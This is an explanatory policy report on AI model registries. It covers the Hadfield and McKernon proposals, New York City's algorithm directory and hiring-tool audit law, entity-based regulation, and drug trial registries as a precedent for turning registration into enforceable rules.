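# AI model registries and the enforcement of AI rules

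## What is an AI model registry?

An AI model registry is an official list in which developers or users must record their AI systems, including who is responsible for each system and what it does. Governments keep similar lists of companies, medicines, pesticides, industrial chemicals and nuclear material. AI registries are newer and vary considerably from place to place. New York City lists the tools its own agencies use, China lists certain online services, and European Union law calls for a list of systems used in ways it classes as high-risk. The basic argument for all of these registries is that a regulator cannot check whether a system follows the rules if it does not know the system exists.

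### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is the trained core of an AI product. Most advanced models are neural networks, which are in practice very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer processes text, images or other data and adjusts the parameters until the model predicts that data well. The models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

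People use an AI system, which combines a model with an interface, instructions, filters and sometimes connections to other software. ChatGPT is a system that has run several models over the years. One model can also be part of thousands of systems that other companies sell under their own names, so a law that requires models to be registered will produce a very different list from one that requires systems to be registered. A provider develops or sells an AI system. A deployer uses it in its own work, such as a hospital that buys a program for reading scans.

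Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A threshold of 10^26 operations means a one followed by 26 zeros. The measure is attractive to lawmakers because developers can calculate it from their hardware and the length of the training run. It is also a rough guide to what a model can do, though better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws define frontier models by training compute because lawmakers have lacked a capability test they trust enough to put in a statute.

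### The parts of a registry

A registry's designers must decide who has to register, what gets its own entry, which event triggers the duty to register, what information an entry contains, who may read it, and what happens to those who don't register. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) gives the fullest treatment of these choices for AI and compares them with practice in other industries.

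The duty to register usually starts at a threshold. REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, covers substances that a company makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. For AI, McKernon and colleagues suggest requiring registration of any model that exceeds 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one), or 10^12 parameters active during use. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations would apply to models trained mainly on material from dangerous fields such as biological weapons, or shown to make work in those fields easier. They chose the numbers in 2024 to exclude every model on the market before that year.

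The unit of registration, meaning what gets its own entry, is harder to define for AI models than for most products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets one entry cover a medicine sold in several strengths, but requires a separate entry for a version that enters the body by a different route. AI models have no such natural boundaries. OpenAI published GPT-3 as eight models, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer group versions into a family and describe the most capable member in full. A new version would need a complete new submission if it exceeded the previous best by about 20 per cent in size, compute or data. This would tempt developers to put everything into one family, so the proposal would also apply the strictest requirement for any member to the whole family.

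A registry can also list uses of AI, companies or, in more recent proposals, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which basic registration gives each agent a unique identifier. A fuller tier records the agent's function, its deployer, the data it may access and its degree of autonomy, and offers legal protections in return.

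The event that triggers registration determines how early a regulator gets information. In the United States, companies register new drugs before clinical trials begin and pesticides before manufacture, while regulators review nuclear plants from the design phase. McKernon and colleagues choose public deployment as the trigger for AI models, meaning the point just before outsiders get access. Earlier entries would lack information that developers don't yet have, such as test results, and would cover many models that are never released. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model could do harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or if developers lose control of it during testing.

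A registry can be partly public. Under REACH, for example, the public can see a chemical's classification and labelling but not its full composition. Sanctions range from none to fines, removal from the registry, or a ban on using anything unregistered.

### One chatbot under four kinds of law

Three other legal instruments are easily confused with registration. Suppose a small company, Harbour Software, builds a chatbot called Dose, which answers questions about medicines, and sells it to a chain of pharmacies.

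Under a registration law, Harbour sends the authority its name and address, a description of Dose and the name of the model inside it. An official checks that the form is complete and issues a number. The authority does not judge whether Dose gives good answers, and Harbour may launch it even if officials think it shouldn't. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) described the same limit, writing that registration contains "no provision for denying the right to engage in the activity" to anyone willing to be listed. He gave the example of taxis. If every cab displays a number and the city keeps a list of drivers, a passenger who is robbed at night only has to remember the number for the driver to be traced.

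Under a licensing system, by contrast, Harbour needs the authority's permission before launching Dose. It must apply with evidence that Dose is safe, and the authority can refuse. Launching without permission is an offence. To make these decisions, the authority needs a standard for judging medical chatbots and staff to apply it.

Under a third kind of law, Harbour must write a safety report on Dose and post it on its own website. The report may well contain more information than a registry entry would. But an official who wants to check compliance must already know that Harbour exists and that the law covers it. If Harbour posts nothing, the official has no list that would show it is missing.

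The last instrument is an incident database, which records a product only after someone reports that something went wrong. Six months after launch, Dose gives a customer the wrong quantity of a heart drug, the customer ends up in hospital, and a doctor files a report. The database now has a record for Dose, but not for a competitor's chatbot that has harmed nobody or whose harms nobody has reported. The FDA keeps manufacturers' listings of their medical devices separate from reports of injuries and malfunctions. McKernon and colleagues likewise say that a model registry doesn't need to include incident reports, though they would like officials to be able to match each incident to a registered model.

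Real laws combine these instruments. Under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, many services only have to file, but a service that carries news also needs a permit, which is a licence in the full sense.

### From New York's directory to a national proposal

New York City came first. In May 2018 it set up a task force to advise on rules for automated decision systems in its agencies. At the task force's first public forum, in April 2019, members confirmed that they had still not received a list of the systems the city was running, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a campaign group. Without the list, they did not know which systems the rules would cover.

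That November, after the task force had reported, Mayor Bill de Blasio signed the City of New York's *Executive Order No. 50* (2019). It created a post for an official to design a reporting procedure for agencies and a public website about their tools. The order contained no list of tools and no penalty. The first directory covered 2020. Jeff Thamkittikasem's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting* recorded 16 tools from nine agencies, while another 35 agencies reported none. To qualify for reporting, a tool had to rest on complex data analysis, support an agency's decisions and have a material effect on the public. In that first year, agencies reported only tools that used AI or machine learning or that handled personal information.

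Each entry covered a tool in use, whatever its technology, and gave the agency, the tool's name, the date it came into use, its purpose and how it worked. One entry described a model that the child welfare agency used to pick about 3,000 of some 56,000 investigations a year for extra review. Another described the procedure that matches pupils to schools, a well-known algorithm that few people would call AI. A 2021 city law has since given the reporting a firmer legal basis, and the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools from 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools in 2022.

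China placed the duty to file on companies. Its *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by DigiChina) took effect on 1 March 2022. They require providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to file with the authorities within ten working days of starting the service.

Neither scheme was designed with frontier models in mind. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a registry for them. It was a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose president at the time was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. The three wrote that governments'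 knowledge of the leading models depended entirely on what the companies had chosen to disclose.

Hadfield and colleagues proposed that governments set a threshold near or slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. Developers of models above it would confidentially tell the registry about the models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, without handing over the models themselves. It would become unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to use its services. The draft of the European Union's AI Act at the time would have put the details of such models in a public database, but Hadfield and colleagues preferred confidentiality, to protect trade secrets. They wanted no further requirements attached for the time being.

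They also expected registration to separate "scrupulous actors" from the rest, since a company that avoided such a light requirement would look suspicious. But officials can suspect that company only if they learn about its model from a source other than the registry.

The plan is also slightly closer to licensing than the paper suggests. It includes de-registration as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Combined with a ban on using unregistered models, this would let the authority take a model off the market, much as it could by revoking a licence. The grounds would be narrower, however, because the authority could act only on a false or incomplete entry, regardless of how safe or dangerous the model was.

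### Registration without a licence

The September 2024 report works out the idea in detail. Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield wrote it, with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators, so it is more a development of the Carnegie proposal than independent support for it. Its guiding rule is to ask for information that developers already have and leave out anything that serves no stated purpose.

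| Subject | What a developer would report | What the proposal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact | Ownership, revenue and major clients, which are optional extras |
| Openness | Whether users can obtain the parameters, the training data and the source code | Any limit on open release |
| Size | Total parameters (within 10 per cent) and the average number active in use | |
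| Training compute | All operations, including later fine-tuning, within 10 per cent | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, within 5 per cent, and types, such as text, video or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General design, number and types of layers | Detail that would let a rival copy the model |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity; name of any cloud provider | Location of data centres |
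| Security | Measures that protect the model, its data and its code | A required level of protection, for now |
| Testing | Methods and results of tests the developer has run | Any prescribed test |
| Functions | A few sentences on purpose and major alternative uses | A full account of possible uses |
| After release | Which safety indicators the developer watches, and what it does when one is exceeded | Direct monitoring by government |

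Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Nearly all the information in them would stay confidential, but anyone could look up whether a given model was registered, partly because McKernon and colleagues would also require business customers to check.

Their main reason for stopping short of a licence is that licensing suits mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and know which precautions work. In 2024, AI safety tests, security standards and incident reporting were still immature, so a licensing authority would have enforced standards whose effects nobody understood well. Licences also cost both sides more, would probably delay new models, and would provoke resistance from the companies. This last, political concern also explains some of the gaps in the table, such as the sources of training data, which they leave out largely because they expect a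 fight over them.

The argument from immaturity is sound only until good tests exist. It then becomes an argument for requiring them, as McKernon and colleagues accept. They deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet their list of what it could later support includes licensing, mandatory off-switches and restricted access to the most powerful models. Friedman thought registration tends to lead to licensing, and he blamed the members of the trade, who gain when it is harder for newcomers to enter. Whether or not the AI industry plays that role, both supporters and opponents of stricter rules have reason to see a registry as a first step.

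The registry's design would matter even if no second step followed. With the entries in the table, an official could tell which models had crossed a compute threshold and whom to contact about them, but could not enforce a copyright rule from the registry, because no entry names the sources of the training data. A rule about conduct during training would also be hard to enforce, since the developer registers only when the model is ready for release. Regulators do have other sources, such as complaints, leaks and inspections, and a complete list is of little use if nobody acts on it. This report tests the claim that choices about who registers, what they register, when they do so and what information they provide determine which AI rules a regulator can enforce.

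## How does an entry in a registry make a rule enforceable?

Suppose a law requires providers of medical chatbots to test them for dosage errors before launch and to send the regulator a safety report by 31 March each year. Harbour Software, a fictional company that makes the pharmacy chatbot Dose, skips the test and sends no report. Before officials can fine Harbour, they need to know who is responsible for Dose, which product the duty covers and when the duty fell due. They also need a record to compare with the facts, some sign that Harbour has broken the rule, and the power to impose a penalty. A registry can supply much, but not all, of this.

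### From the rule to the penalty

Dose runs on another company's model, Harbour built the product, and the pharmacies may offer it under their own brand. If something goes wrong, each of them can say that the duty to test belonged to someone else. A registration form on which one company accepts the role of provider establishes in advance who has that duty. People who bring private lawsuits need the same information. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a US company doing business in a state must name someone who will accept legal papers at a known address, so a person with a claim doesn't have to track down the owners.

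The system needs an identity too. Harbour might have tested the English version of Dose but not the Spanish one. If both versions share a name, Harbour can answer every enquiry with the English results. Officials can see that the Spanish test report is missing if each version has its own number and every report must carry it.

A duty to test before launch also requires a launch date. Companies often release a product to a few customers first and to everyone else months later, and Harbour would prefer the later date. A registry entry commits Harbour to one date, and the deadlines for its annual reports are also counted from that date.

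The entry also gives officials something to check. Suppose Harbour states in its entry that it tested Dose on 1,000 questions and found errors in 2 per cent of the answers, and a former employee later produces files showing 9 per cent. Officials may struggle to prove that a 9 per cent error rate is unlawful, especially if no standard exists. They can prove much more easily that Harbour's statement was false, and they can act on that if the law makes a false entry an offence.

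Someone still has to notice the breach. An official can find a missing report by comparing the registry with the reports received, but a false report looks like a true one until an inspector, a researcher or an insider checks it. The penalty has to come from elsewhere in the law, and somebody has to impose it. Otherwise, a complete registry only identifies the offenders, as happened with thousands of overdue drug trial results.

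### Missing reports and incident rates

If a registry lists 500 medical chatbots and providers file annual reports for 350 of them by 31 March, officials can use the registration number on each report to find the 150 systems without one and write to their providers the next day. Without a registry, officials would have the same 350 reports but could not identify the providers who had failed to file. They would not know whether there were 350 chatbots, in which case every provider had complied, or 3,500, in which case 90% of the reports were missing.

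This calculation will be wrong if the registry is out of date. If providers have withdrawn 30 of the 150 systems without telling anyone, officials will send 30 pointless letters. An incomplete registry causes a more serious error. If another 300 chatbots never registered and never reported, the apparent compliance rate is 70 per cent but the true rate is about 44 per cent. The providers of those 300 systems get no letter, even though they ignored two duties and the providers who do get letters ignored only one. Unless officials have another way of finding unregistered systems, a provider that ignores both duties is less likely to be caught than one that registers but doesn't report.

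A registry also lets officials calculate incident rates. If two companies each report 20 incidents in a year, but one has 2 registered systems and the other has 200, the first has 10 incidents per system and the second has 0.1. An official would probably inspect the first company before the second, whereas the incident reports alone would give no reason to treat them differently.

Comparing incidents per system could still be misleading. If each of the first company's systems has 10 million users and each of the second's has 1,000, the first company has one incident per million users and the second has 100 per million. The comparison works only when the systems have similar numbers of users, so a registry meant for this purpose should record how many people use each one. Even then, a company may have a high rate because it reports its incidents more honestly than others do.

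### Which rules need a registry

Some rules depend on a registry much more than others, mainly because no one who knows about a breach is likely to have a reason to complain.

| Type of rule | What can start a case | Dependence on a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | An official sees that a system has no test record | High: usually only the company's staff know that it skipped the test |
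| Periodic reports | An official matches reports to systems | High: nobody outside the company misses a report they did not expect |
| Recalls | An official looks up every product with the same fault | High: the authority knows the fault but not where to find it |
| Fraud | A victim loses money and complains | Low |
| Injury | A patient, relative or doctor complains | Low for one case, higher for finding similar ones |
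| Discrimination | A rejected applicant complains | Low if the applicant can see the unfair treatment, higher if the bias is statistical |

In a recall, unlike under the other two rules that depend heavily on a list, the authority already knows that something is wrong. Suppose researchers discover that a popular model gives wrong doses for children. If each entry names the model inside the system, as Dose's does, an official can quickly find every affected product. If the registry listed only models, the official would have to get a list of customers from the model's developer.

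Laws against fraud and discrimination long predate AI, and they apply to it without any special statute. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued by the Department of Justice and other US agencies, took this position on automated systems generally. The year before, a tutoring company settled an employment discrimination case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had brought without needing a list of hiring tools. The EEOC had alleged that the company's software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

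A fixed age limit is unusually easy to recognise, though. More often, a biased system passes one group at a somewhat lower rate than another, and a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that civil rights law remains one of the few tools available against such systems. But she writes that the systems can reject people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain, and that the Trump administration is attacking the doctrine of disparate impact. Under that doctrine, a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, whatever the employer intended. Complaints are a poor way to detect this kind of bias, so lawmakers have reason to make employers measure it and publish the results.

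### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the audit on their websites, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate. If the tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.7. In federal practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum and requires employers only to publish the figure.

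The city has a directory of its own agencies' algorithms but not of private employers' hiring tools. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, does not collect the audits in one place, so anyone who wants to read them has to visit each employer's website.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

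This left 373 employers with no audit that the students could find, and Wright and colleagues could not say that any of them had broken the law. They list seven possible explanations:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it.
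- It sends its notices to candidates by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where searchers are unlikely to find them.

Outsiders cannot tell an employer that obeys the law because it uses no tool from one that breaks it by hiding a required audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but they could not calculate a compliance rate because they did not know how many employers had a duty to comply.

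The third explanation matters most because of how the city defined a hiring tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that lets the score count for 60 per cent of each decision is therefore covered, while one that uses the same software but gives equal weight to the score, an interview and a reference is not. Outsiders can't see these weights. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, although some of these may have had no tool. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* (2024) likewise reported that the strict definition had allowed most employers to conclude they were exempt.

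Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum of $547,500 a year. That maximum is uncertain because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means a tool, an applicant or a job advertisement. A federal discrimination case could cost far more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that figure, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This evidence fits well with selective publication but doesn't prove it.

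If the city had required employers to register each hiring tool and upload its audit, officials could have found the audits buried on company websites and noticed when an employer registered a tool but withheld its audit. However, an employer that thought its tool was exempt would not have registered it, so the registry would have had much the same gap as the websites. Wright and colleagues recommend a common repository for audits, but their main proposal is to cover any system that produces a score or ranking of applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it. The two changes belong together because an official can check what a tool produces far more easily than how much a manager relied on it.

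### What the city's regulator did with the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency received two complaints in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Part of the explanation lies with the city's 311 helpline. When the Comptroller's staff rang it to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

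Job seekers also rarely know enough to complain. The city's web page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, explains that people can report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. But an applicant would have to know that the employer had used a tool and that the city's definition covered it. An employer that breaks the audit rule may well break the notice rule too, and then the applicant knows neither.

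DCWP reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with published audits. The list therefore included only companies that had already done at least part of what the law required, and it left out employers that had posted nothing.

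The review also shows the limits of a registry. DCWP had the names and audits of those 32 companies and knew the legal requirements, but it still missed most of the potential violations that the state's auditors identified. DLA Piper reports that the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Listing more companies would not have improved how the agency reviewed their audits.

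DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. Its resources may well have been limited, but the lack of evidence is a weak reason. An agency that waits for complaints and doesn't know which employers use the tools would have little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

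Accounts differ on whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and Schmidt report from the Comptroller's review that the law allows proactive enforcement. The 32-company check suggests that DCWP could at least examine published material without a complaint. Its commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the agency. But DCWP would have to choose whom to subpoena, because it could not sensibly subpoena every employer in New York.

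The agency has since become more aggressive. WilmerHale describes a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of tough enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. A City Council bill from May 2026 would add an office for AI oversight with an online complaints portal. These changes should help the city check known audits and handle complaints, but they don't give it a list of employers that use hiring tools. WilmerHale and DLA Piper both advise employers to inventory their tools, so parts of that list may come to exist in the files of companies and their lawyers.

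Connecticut will instead require employers, from October 2027, to tell applicants when a tool plays a substantial part in a decision and to give its trade name, its purpose and the data it analyses (Washington Legal Foundation, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The law doesn't require a bias audit. The notice is meant to give potential victims the information they need to complain, which could partly replace a registry in discrimination cases. But applicants still depend on the employer to send the notice, and one notice can't show how the tool treated everyone else.

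### Registration as legal infrastructure

Hiring tools are a narrow use of AI. Hadfield, who helped write the registry proposals of 2023 and 2024, makes a broader case for registering frontier models. In her view, debates about AI law have focused on the content of the rules and neglected legal infrastructure, the institutions and procedures through which governments make and apply rules. She borrows the concept of legibility from the political scientist James Scott. States could tax land systematically once they had mapped the plots and recorded who was responsible for each, and they imposed fixed surnames for similar reasons. Governments now register cars, medical devices, pesticides and share offerings.

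Earlier kinds of AI fitted into this system without a registry of their own. If a bank used a program to assess loan applications, for example, the bank's regulator could oversee it. Hadfield argues that general-purpose models are harder to fit in because people can put them to almost any use, their developers cannot fully explain how they work, and companies keep much of what they know secret. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but it can't examine the inside of a model it can access only through the developer's interface.

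Hadfield would therefore set the threshold for registration at the limit of what the government knows about models, which may not be the point at which they become dangerous. As in the earlier proposals, entries would be confidential. Commercial buyers that failed to check a model's registration would face penalties, much as employers do if they hire someone without checking the person's right to work. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that its competitors had not yet tested for, officials could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and buyers would have to stop using them. Hadfield acknowledges that this would need new technology, perhaps an automatic check each time a customer's software calls a model.

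Hadfield's precedents are more varied than they first appear. The US Environmental Protection Agency registers a pesticide only after reviewing its effects on health and the environment, so registration is in effect a licence. Share offerings are a closer match, since the Securities and Exchange Commission requires disclosure but doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment. But investors can read those disclosures and sue over false ones, whereas under her scheme only officials would see the entries and be able to catch a false one. In New York, outsiders compiled the list of audits, and state auditors found the problems that the city had overlooked. A confidential registry would have to employ people who can do both jobs.

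Hadfield does want such people on the staff, and she hopes the registry would become the core of any future AI regulator. This is the most persuasive part of her argument, because a full set of entries would help officials decide which rules to write even if they never fined anyone for an unsafe model. For enforcement, registration gives officials the developer's name, the model's identity and a statement to check. The off-switch goes further by attaching a sanction to the registry itself, but it works only if buyers check the registry.

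### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers rather than their models. Dean Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one.

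They object to using models as the legal trigger for several reasons. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, was small but outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, because OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem before answering. It would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10^26 operations. Training compute is also difficult to define, because a developer might or might not count failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. And some dangers involve no particular model, for example when a spy steals a training method or an employee sabotages the company's security.

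A law that requires an entry for each new model also has to define "new", which is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where US law often places duties on the institution because its products change quickly and its conduct can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A law that placed duties on AI companies might require a developer to report regularly on major new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or running. It might also require the developer to disclose any major decision likely to produce a large gain in capability, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

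Officials would have little trouble identifying missing reports if a rule covered only frontier companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of such companies in the US at five to ten. If ten companies owe a report and seven send one, an official can name the other three without consulting a database. The small number also supports a simpler objection to frontier registries, which is that regulators already know the leading laboratories, such as OpenAI, and don't need registration to identify them.

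This is true of the companies. But Wright and colleagues also knew the name of every employer in their study. They didn't know which ones used a hiring tool, which was what mattered for the rule. Similarly, an official who knows a laboratory's name and address still doesn't know which models it has finished training, which ones its staff already use, or whether it has tested them. If there were ten laboratories, the official could ask each one and keep the answers on file. This is far more practical than questioning every employer in New York, but if the answers covered each model, the file would be a small registry.

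Company reports have a related weakness, because if a developer leaves a model out, the official has no earlier entry that would reveal the omission. Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid having to define a new model, but a developer would still have to decide which capabilities and decisions were major enough to report. They accept that such measurement problems would remain. Outsiders also can't normally see a private company's research budget, let alone its plans for the current year, so officials might have to rely on the company to declare that it meets their spending threshold.

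Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two further objections. The first is that a developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below the spending threshold. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous capabilities might spread to cheaper models, made by companies that spend far less than $1 billion. They concede that they have no very good solution for that case. Officials could then no longer rely on knowing every developer, so a registry would become more useful, but only if its own threshold were low enough to include the cheaper models.

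The better approach depends on the rule. A duty to appoint a chief risk officer or guard against theft by employees applies to the company, so officials can start enforcing it with the names of ten companies. A duty to test every model before staff begin using it requires a record of the models, whoever keeps it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a hybrid, in which the law would cover all the frontier activities of any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would then need to know of only one such model, but if the company had never released it, they would probably have to learn of it from the company.

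## What did drug trial registries make countable, and was it enforced?

AI registries are too new to show whether an official list leads to enforcement, but clinical trial registries have a longer record. The United States opened a public one in 2000, and researchers have since compared its entries with what was published and with what the law required. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by comparing patients who receive it with others who receive a placebo or an older treatment. The sponsor is the company, university or public body responsible for the trial.

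### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

Doctors learn about drugs largely from trials published in medical journals. If companies publish the trials in which a drug worked and withhold those in which it failed, the drug will look better than it is. Doctors can't detect this even by reading the journals carefully, because journals don't list the trials that companies never submitted.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and checked whether each trial had been published in a journal. The FDA's files include trials that failed, because a company must tell the agency about a trial beforehand if it wants to use it to win approval.

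| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 94 per cent appeared positive, but by the FDA's count, the true share among all trials, including unpublished ones, was 51 per cent. The drugs' effects also looked 32 per cent larger in print, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review of similar cases. The FDA had approved all 12 drugs, so the missing trials don't prove that the drugs were useless, but doctors were choosing treatments based on inflated figures.

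The FDA had the full list all along. It used the list to decide whether to approve drugs, and correcting the journals was not part of its job.

### The journals' rule and the 2007 law

In 1997, Congress ordered the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. In May 2005, it held about 13,000 entries.

The editors of leading medical journals then enforced registration where the law had not. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its members would no longer publish unregistered trials. Sponsors had to register trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 before the first patient joined. Trials already under way had until September. Between May and October 2005, the number of entries on ClinicalTrials.gov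 rose by 73 per cent, from 13,153 to 22,714, according to Deborah Zarin, Tony Tse and Nicholas Ide's *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005).

The editors had no legal authority, but researchers need publications and companies need articles to show to doctors. The journals acted as gatekeepers, third parties that refuse what is not registered. Many sponsors did only as much as the editors seemed likely to check. Companies left the main outcome field blank in about a quarter of the trials they registered in those months.

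The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a legal duty for many trials and added a duty to report results. The FDA (2024) summarised the rules in a letter about enforcement. A sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. It must normally submit a summary of the results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement for the main outcome, though extensions are possible. The duties don't cover small early (phase 1) trials, feasibility studies of medical devices, or studies that only observe patients.

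Penalties can reach $10,000 a day, Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. The government can also withhold research grants and, in serious cases, prosecute. But the regulations that filled in the details took effect only in January 2017. In practice, the law began to apply to trials with results due after January 2018, according to *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford University.

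In principle, an entry in this registry gives officials nearly everything they need to start a case. It names a "responsible party", gives the trial a permanent number, sets the date from which the deadline runs and records in advance what the researchers plan to measure.

### Naming the outcome in advance

That last item addresses misleading reporting in trials that do get published. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* combined the 74 antidepressant trials with 31 trials of drugs approved after 2008. The FDA had judged 52 of these 105 trials negative or questionable, and 25 of those 52 had appeared in a journal. Subtracting the earlier counts suggests that companies published about 11 of 16 such trials for the newer drugs, compared with 14 of 36 for the older ones. The subtraction is rough, since some of the older trials may have been published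 late, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from registration. However, 10 of the 25 published trials were reported as positive, because researchers had left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome with a secondary one.

By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent probability of appearing beneficial on any one measure. If researchers take 20 unrelated measures, the probability that the drug appears beneficial on at least one is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40 per cent. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can then report that measure as the trial's purpose. Naming the main outcome in advance brings the probability back to 2.5 per cent, provided that someone makes the researchers keep to that choice.

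*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked for signs of this effect in heart disease research. It covered every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012 with direct costs above $500,000 a year, which gave 55 published trials. Researchers publish most trials of this size whatever the result, so unpublished failures were unlikely to distort the comparison much.

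Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8 per cent). All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the two periods might have looked much alike if the researchers had been free to present those measures as the main result.

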